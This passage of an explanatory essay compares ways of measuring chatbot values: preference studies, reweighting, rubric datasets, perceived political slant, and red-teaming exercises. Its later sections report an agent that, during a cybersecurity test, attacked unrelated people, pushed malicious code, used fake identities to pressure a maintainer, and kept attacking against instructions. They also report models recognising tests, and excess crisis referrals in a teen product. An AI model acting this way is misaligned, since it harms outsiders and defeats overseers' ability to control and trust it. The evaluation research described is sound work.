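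Participants chose their own questions, but the researchers asked each person for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. These instructions produced many more conversations about abortion, religion and relationships, which solves the problem that moral questions are a small share of ordinary traffic. However, the resulting mix of topics is artificial, and even a study of 8,011 conversations can miss rare behaviour. Something that appears in 0.01% of conversations would be expected less than once in a sample of that size.

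Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant continued with the one they rated highest. The researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words so that length would have little influence on the ratings. This makes it easier to compare the content of the answers, but it also rules out objections to long answers that people raise in real use, such as the woman's complaint about a six-paragraph lecture.

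Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Unlike a choice between two answers, a slider can show that both are bad or that one is far better. But one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

Participants said beforehand which qualities mattered to them in general. After each conversation, they rated how much various reasons had influenced their choice and commented in their own words. The two sets of answers were only weakly related, so a survey of people's principles would have poorly predicted the reasons they gave for particular choices.

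### Whether volunteers would have agreed

Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower among PRISM's recruited participants than among the arena's volunteers, while some open models, such as the small zephyr-7b, ranked significantly higher.

The difference could be due to the questions as much as the people. Arena visitors ask many questions about coding and other tasks, and topic also affected rankings within PRISM. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Rankings also varied by region: Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, and a Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, because the order of the top ten models varied widely across random samples of 100 people.

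Arena voters and recruited participants both seem to dislike refusals. PRISM participants gave refusals lower scores, and they also marked down phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though less severely. Paid participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues disliked refusals too, so the arena's votes against them are unlikely to be peculiar to volunteers. The two groups may differ on flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that arena voters favoured agreement with users' invalid moral claims, while the recruited annotators of Community Alignment did not.

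None of these comparisons had users and recruited people judge the same answers. A company could do this by taking a random sample of answers that users had rated and, with the users' permission, showing recruits the same questions and answers. If the ratings differed, the reason might be that the users were a different sort of people or that they had wanted something from the chatbot. The company could find out which by including recruits who had recently faced the same problem as the users.

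### What reweighting can repair

Instead of recruiting a new sample, a developer could adjust the feedback it already has. Reweighting gives more influence to groups that are scarce among the raters and less to groups that are overrepresented:

adjusted result = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × group's average rating)

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 40, and 60% of these younger users approve of the advice to leave the partner's phone alone, compared with 90% of older users. Approval among all users is then 75%. If 80% of the people who rate the advice are under 40, but the raters in each age group are otherwise typical of that group, the raw ratings show 66% approval. Reweighting by age corrects this to 75%.

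The correction fails if the decision to rate depends on the opinion itself. Suppose that, within each age group, people who disapprove are five times as likely to rate the advice, as in the earlier example of thumb ratings. Approval then appears to be 23% among younger users and 64% among older ones. Reweighting to match the population's ages gives an overall estimate of 44%, even though a large majority actually approves.

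Reweighting also makes the result less precise. If 20 of 1,000 raters are over 65 but should count for 20% of the total, each receives a weight of 10. Statisticians estimate the effective sample size by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, the 1,000 ratings are only as informative as about 377 from a balanced sample. If none of the raters are over 65, reweighting cannot represent that group's views.

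Results also depend on which groups are surveyed. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to gender-related questions on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The answers came from a model without safety training, so many were objectionable. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them as about 27% more so than liberals did. A sample with too many men or liberals would therefore give a distorted average, though reweighting could reduce the distortion.

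But people within each group also disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, measured separately, and ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the political and ethnic groups. Knowing someone's gender or politics therefore helps only a little in predicting how they will judge a particular answer. On the question of the phone, whether someone has been deceived by a partner might matter more than their age or party, and few developers would know that about their users.

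These differences can carry over into training. Ali and colleagues trained seven models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings gave more emotionally aware answers than those trained on conservatives'. The gaps were about 3 to 5 percentage points. The experiment shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers, it doesn't show which version each group would have preferred.

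### How OpenAI used participants' reasons

Even ratings from a balanced sample don't show what people objected to. OpenAI tried to find out by consulting the public on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Its report, *Collective alignment* (2025), covers about 1,000 participants in 19 countries. They didn't read the Model Spec itself, but each reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four answers to each, and explained their choices.

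A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, which is open to interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'.

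OpenAI looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Model Spec, partly by hand and partly with language models. Staff then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included updated guidelines on political content. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

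The review also covered harms that participants had no reason to think about, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. Someone who judges a single request for erotica may not consider how the same rule would affect children.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset published by OpenAI researchers in January 2026, makes more direct use of participants' reasons. It uses data from the same consultation. After ranking the answers to a request, participants saw six criteria that an answer might meet, such as presenting both sides. They rated each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The researchers used language models to help remove unclear or irrelevant entries, leaving about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

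The list of criteria for a request is called a rubric, and there are two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, including those that conflict. CoVal-core rewrites and merges them, then keeps up to four that are highly rated and supposed to be compatible. An answer's score on CoVal-core is the share of criteria it meets. On CoVal-full, each criterion that the answer meets contributes:

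average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The total is then divided by the highest possible score. The fourth root limits the advantage of criteria that many people rated. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that only its writer saw and rated 10 contributes the same amount. This protects unusual views but also gives weight to eccentric ones.

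To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 685 returning participants and 297 new ones, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Both groups ranked the higher-scoring answer above the other a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's overall ranking better, matching it on about 75% of pairs for CoVal-full and 76% for CoVal-core. Individual rankings are harder to predict partly because people disagree. If 65 of 100 people prefer one answer, even a perfect prediction of the group's favourite will be wrong about the other 35.

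The test favoured the rubrics in one respect, because one of the three answers to each request was an earlier answer that the researchers had rewritten to meet more of the criteria. With the four original answers, the scores matched the group's ranking on only 61% and 58% of pairs, even though the participants who ranked those answers had also supplied the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly because the sets of answers differed. Still, the lower figures suggest that the rubrics capture only part of what people care about.

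The researchers also used the rubrics to compare five versions of GPT-5. Versions that reason before answering scored higher than the corresponding chat versions. An internal version that more often complies with harmful requests scored lowest. In one example, a user wanted to adopt a child from Guatemala using forged papers and bribes. Both GPT-5-Chat and GPT-5-Thinking refused, but only GPT-5-Thinking also met the rubric's criteria for explaining the legal risks and referring the user to experts in Guatemalan adoption law.

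Another example shows how the method can go wrong. A parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core rubric required the model to avoid personal opinions and also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones, two requirements that are hard to meet together. GPT-5-Chat received credit for both, but its published answer never affirms that same-sex relationships are equally legitimate. It leaves a blank for the family's own belief and recommends kindness towards people who differ. Readers can find such mistakes because the criteria are public, whereas a preference model gives only a score.

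### When perception is the measure

Some questions are about what people perceive. Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, of Dartmouth and Stanford, studied whether Americans see a political slant in chatbots' answers. In the study, described in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Participants compared answers side by side without knowing which model had written them.

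*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, whose average was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the second strongest perceived slant, although the company promotes them as unbiased.

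Democrats had less reason than Republicans to object to a slant towards the Democratic side, so their agreement is good evidence that the perception is widespread. User complaints could not have shown this, because critics could have dismissed them as partisan if Republicans had sent most of them. The conclusion is about perception, so it doesn't depend on the participants being right.

The conclusion is weaker if a developer treats perceived slant as actual bias. Hall told Harrison that an answer people consider neutral may be factually wrong, and that a correct one may seem slanted. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers better and less biased, and trusted them more. A neutral answer is easy to defend on the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about values. But a model that gave equal weight to both sides of a settled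 factual question could also seem fair while misleading its users.

Perceived understanding is also different from shared values. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot designed to act like a friend. They then interviewed participants for two hours using a set of exercises called the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit. Participants explored a map of the topics they had discussed, rated answers that an AI system had written in their place, and compared two charts of their values, one based on their own answers to a 57-item questionnaire and the other on answers an AI system had given for them based on their chats.

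By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, but only 7 agreed that AI can have them. When choosing between the two charts without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one based on their own replies and 5 preferred the AI system's. The participants were in their twenties and came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, so these proportions are weak evidence about other people. Yun and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation can make an AI system's description of someone seem more accurate than it is.

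Even an accurate portrait would not show that a chatbot will treat its user well. A system that knows the woman values loyalty could help her act on that value or use it to manipulate her, a danger the researchers call "weaponized empathy". A later paper on this work, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), reports that the AI system had changed how participants saw their own values. The system was therefore partly responsible for their approval of its portrait, as with people whose moral judgements a chatbot had shifted.

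Larger studies of perceived alignment have begun. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested questionnaire items on 601 people in the US and the UK, using six scenarios. In one, a medical robot overrides a patient's wishes to enforce health goals that its purchaser set. The purchaser and the patient could rate the robot's alignment very differently.

### Averages and disagreement

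Most of these studies combine people's answers into one result. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) argue that this hides disagreement. They analysed what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, but only 49% mentioned it, and no other value reached 25%.

People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources that experts trust, some wanted all sides of an argument, and some wanted facts even if they were unpopular. Of the participants who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Among those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Many people also attached conditions that a choice between two answers can't record, such as that a chatbot should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

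The average result can also improve while a minority does worse. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 people choosing one model for everyone in the US sample. Compared with representative panels, panels of white participants chose models that suited the population as a whole better but suited non-white participants less well. No single model suited everyone, and even the most popular one would be a participant's first choice among four only 45% of the time.

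Some of the disagreement may be less serious than it looks. The written answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale accept that a person who asks for sources has not rejected hearing all sides. A model could often provide both. Only 38 of the 1,500 participants opposed safety restrictions outright. The exact divisions are also uncertain, because two people who sorted the same answers into categories agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49). But none of this resolves the disagreement where people want opposite things, as with human-like behaviour.

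Researchers can also keep the disagreement in the data. Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings combined in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for using only answers that all raters agreed on. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well (0.229), although it hides who disagreed. The advantage may therefore come more from recording how toxic people found an answer, which a majority vote discards, than from preserving each person's view.

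CoVal-full keeps conflicting criteria so that others can combine them differently, and CoVal recommends reporting results for separate groups. The shorter core version can leave out criteria that participants favoured. In one request, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. Participants favoured a clear moral objection to discrimination, but also a neutral tone that didn't scold the user. The core rubric includes neither. Its four criteria are a warning about legal risks, a challenge to the stereotype, the business case for women leaders and no encouragement of men-only advertising. A model could meet all four without saying that discrimination is wrong.

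Developers could also let people choose instead of looking for a single answer. Hall suggested to Harrison that companies might offer models with different political views, so that no company would seem to dictate values to everyone, but he worried that people would hear only what they already believed. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale favour some personalisation and cite a proposal to allow it only within limits set by the community. Personalisation would work well for tone or humour, but it wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should help the woman unlock her partner's phone, because a version that suited her could harm him. The community would still need one rule for both of them on whether the limits allow that request.

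## Comparison with systematic red-teaming

Participants in a preference study mostly judge a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions. Red-teaming is an organised attempt to make a system behave badly, in order to find its faults before they hurt anyone.

### How an exercise works

The organiser first names the harms to look for. For the chatbot in the example, one harm might be helping a person spy on a partner. The organiser then recruits testers, who try to get the chatbot to do this, for instance by posing as a jealous husband or a worried wife. Afterwards someone labels each conversation as a failure or a success. If the chatbot helped with the spying in 12 of 200 conversations, the organiser reports a failure rate of 6%.

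Unlike a share of thumbs-down ratings, this figure covers every conversation, including those in which nothing went wrong. But it measures how often the chatbot fails when testers are trying to make it fail. The rate among ordinary users who mention a partner's phone could be much lower, or it could be higher if the testers never phrased the question as real users do.

The testers can be experts, a crowd or another AI system. Experts can recognise a dangerous answer that a layperson would miss. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's alliance for this purpose, which brings in universities, independent researchers and regional specialists. Crowds cost less and have more varied ideas. In automated red-teaming, a language model writes the prompts and often another one grades the answers. This allows thousands of attempts but adds the weaknesses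 of LLM judges.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early crowd exercise at Anthropic, in which 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get offensive or harmful answers from language models. The models came in three sizes and four versions, three of which had some safety measure. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of each attempt, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They considered about 35% of attempts successful.

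The researchers thought "harmful" was too complex and subjective to define, so they left the decision to the workers. They then used many of the workers' choices to train a preference model for harmlessness. The exercise therefore also served as a preference study, and the workers' idea of harm became part of the training signal.

Reviewers often disagreed with the workers' ratings. Three reviewers each rated 1,000 of the attempts, and agreement among the four raters, including the original worker, was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure. The failure rate found in such an exercise therefore depends a good deal on who labels the attempts.

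The attempts were also less varied than their number suggests. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them, and some workers reused a template with a few words changed so they could finish more paid tasks. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code. In their own informal tests, the researchers found a kind of successful attack missing from the data.

The version that was hardest to break wrote 16 replies and showed the two that the preference model scored as least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues thought it often stayed harmless by being evasive. A red team that counts only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything, whereas arena voters would rate that model very low. Red-teaming, in turn, can catch harmful answers that voters reward.

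### Public exercises

In August 2023, a contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas opened red-teaming to the public. Leading AI companies supplied their models, and *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) describes the contest as the first public event of its kind. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models on 21 topics, according to the results report quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. If the conversations were spread evenly, each model had about 100 on each topic, which is enough to find common faults but could easily miss rare ones.

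Later exercises have recruited participants across languages and cultures. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran one in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that had helped organise the DEF CON contest. More than 350 participants in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that no organisation could test so many languages alone.

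IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that the 2026 challenge had over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries and addressed a different subject, whether AI applications leak data. It is easier to determine whether an application revealed a private record than whether a remark is a stereotype, but data leaks have less to do with the system's values.

Some red-teaming exercises are small. For *RedVox* (2026), 52 researchers from seven institutions tested models that process speech, with 18 working in English, 10 in German, 9 in Italian and 8 each in French and Spanish. Eight testers can show that a model has a fault when it handles French, but not how many French speakers would object to it.

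Testers who belong to a stereotyped group may know best what to look for. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), participants probed models for prejudice about South Korea's provincial universities, using prompts based on discrimination they had experienced or feared. The work also increased their distress and lowered their regard for their own group, and organisers have to weigh these harms against the value of what such testers know.

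### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

Organisations outside AI companies can test a finished product through ordinary accounts. In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. That October, Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published the results of a test in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after.

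The test included 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, so ChatGPT's answers could not influence the standard. The table shows what share of the answers to those 201 prompts included each kind of help. "Any resource" means a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource.

| Help included in the answer | Before launch | After launch |
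|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Common Sense Media expected ChatGPT to offer a crisis resource at least 95% of the time for the most severe harms. ChatGPT fell short on three of these five harms, including suicide and self-harm, and the nonprofit rated it an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. The testers also checked for excessive caution and found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts thought none of them needed one.

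The evidence that answers fell short of the standard is stronger than the evidence that the launch made them worse. The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six answers, and OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Common Sense Media also didn't measure how much its raters agreed. Its clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound, so the main failure was what the answers left out.

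In a separate test, the nonprofit linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and had testers explicitly discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. No parent's account received an alert. OpenAI told the nonprofit that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that, and others for longer. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the institute that ran the test receives some of its funding from makers of products it evaluates, though it claims full editorial independence.

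Thumb ratings would probably not have revealed these faults. A teenager who receives a kind answer without a hotline number may not realise that anything is missing. One who dreads a parent finding out may be glad that no alert was sent, and the parent would not know to complain.

The testers also encountered OpenAI's own feedback collection. While one of them was posing as a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices, ChatGPT showed two answers and asked, "Which response do you prefer?" A real teenager in that state might choose the answer that confirmed a delusion, and OpenAI would record the choice as an ordinary preference.

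### The arithmetic of rare faults

Red-teaming and user reports tend to miss different faults, partly because of the numbers involved. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent, representative tests all miss it is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − p)^n

If a fault occurs in one conversation per thousand, 500 tests have about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of missing it. It would take about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 500 tests find nothing, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 cases in a million conversations.

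The number of reports that a developer can expect from N conversations, if a share r of the affected users report the fault, is:

expected reports = N × p × r

A fault that occurs in one of every thousand conversations will occur about 1,000 times in a million. If one in a hundred affected users reports it, that produces ten reports. Users can therefore expose a fault that a moderately large test would probably miss. Real problems can be this rare. Anthropic, for example, found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

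But someone has to notice the ten reports. If users complain about slow replies, wrong dates and other problems in 0.5% of the remaining conversations, the developer also receives about 5,000 of those complaints. The ten reports are then 0.2% of the total, and a support team could answer each with the kind of standard message Allan Brooks received.

The advantage of large numbers also disappears if affected users have no reason to complain. If only one in 10,000 reports the fault, the developer has about a 10% chance of hearing about it. For flattery that users enjoy, or a missing hotline number that they don't notice, the reporting rate r may be close to zero, so a billion conversations could contain a million cases and produce no reports.

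Red-teamers improve their chances of finding a fault by asking questions that make it more likely to appear. If it appears in one of every 50 targeted conversations, 500 such conversations should reveal it about ten times, and the chance of missing it entirely falls to about 1 in 24,000. This works only if somebody thinks to look for the fault. For example, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

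### Misconduct with no user present

Some misconduct gets no ratings because no user sees it. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, may work for hours without anyone reading along. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such a case in July 2026.

UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*, an agent took action against real people or organisations unrelated to the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

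No user could have rated Mythos 5's behaviour, because nobody was chatting with it and the person it tried to deceive was not a user of the product. AISI's formal test measured the models' hacking skill and was not designed to catch this behaviour, which came to light when AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. AISI had given the agents internet access, with some safety filters switched off, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. These conditions differ from those of a public release, so the incident doesn't show how often the released models would behave this way.

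In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident in a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue its task in some trials and asked it about the situation in others. With more evidence, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Yet when left to continue its task, it went on attacking in every trial they observed, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 trials.

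Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models.

The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is a serious problem for anyone who evaluates a model's values. A person who rated its answer to the direct question could reasonably have approved of it, and a moral questionnaire would have recorded the same good answer, but the model's actions expressed different values. Neither user ratings nor red-teaming can find this kind of fault if people examine only what a model says.

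### Denominators, severity and realism

To calculate a failure rate, evaluators need to know the number of cases in which the fault could have occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in another exercise.

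A rate can also mislead when its denominator is very large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns other tests, in which Claude models broke into real systems after an error left them connected to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which the models might have had internet access found three incidents, or one in 47,000. A fourth was found in transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to be examined more closely. In most of the others, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything.

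A developer who relies on user reports knows how many conversations took place, but usually not how many could have triggered the fault or how many affected users didn't report it. Ten reports of bad advice about a partner's phone suggest a common fault if 20 people asked about it, but possibly a rare one if 20,000 did.

Red-teamers can also take severity into account, which thumb ratings don't record. Common Sense Media rates each harm by how severe and how likely it is, so good homework help can't make up for mishandling a conversation about suicide. The weights are a matter of judgement, but the organiser at least has to choose them.

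User feedback is more realistic than red-teaming because users bring their own troubles, sometimes return for weeks, and live with the results, while a tester only plays a part, such as someone whose partner may be unfaithful. Models may also recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay because it so often recognised that the situation was simulated. They think the better behaviour of Opus 5.5, a newer Claude model, may partly reflect awareness that its alignment was being tested. A good test result could then overstate how well a model behaves with ordinary users.

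### Who decides what counts as a failure

A common objection to red-teaming is that a list of harms reflects the values of whoever wrote it. Ganguli and colleagues gave their reviewers 20 topic labels, drawn from earlier research, technology companies' moderation rules and the team's own reading of the worst conversations. The reviewers often chose "Other", which suggests the list left out harms people had noticed. Instructions to testers may also matter, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines their influence through past exercises and simulated attacks on five models.

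Red-teamers know that harm is hard to define. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 of them. Interviewees said that whether an answer is harmful can depend on law, culture and language. One thought scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to some of these questions than computer scientists, but none of the 22 had red-teamed language models with experts from outside computer science.

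In the example of the partner's phone, a team concerned with privacy would count any help with unlocking it as a failure. A team that works with victims of domestic violence might make an exception for a woman looking for evidence of threats against her, or might worry more about abusers who would tell the same story. Both teams could work carefully and still report different failure rates for the same answers.

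A defender of red-teaming can reply that a published list is open to criticism, and that anyone who rejects it can relabel the answers by another standard. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also depends on the rater's values, but nobody else can see what those are. Testers can avoid part of the dispute by using a company's own rules. Common Sense Media did this with OpenAI's guidance for users under 18, which tells the model not to suggest that it has personal feelings for them. A reader who thinks such remarks are harmless can still agree that the company broke its promise. But the company then sets the standard, so the test can't show whether its rules are right.

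Recruiting a wider range of testers answers only part of the objection. Participants in Singapore's first exercise could point out stereotypes the organisers had never heard of, but the organisers had already chosen stereotypes as the topic.
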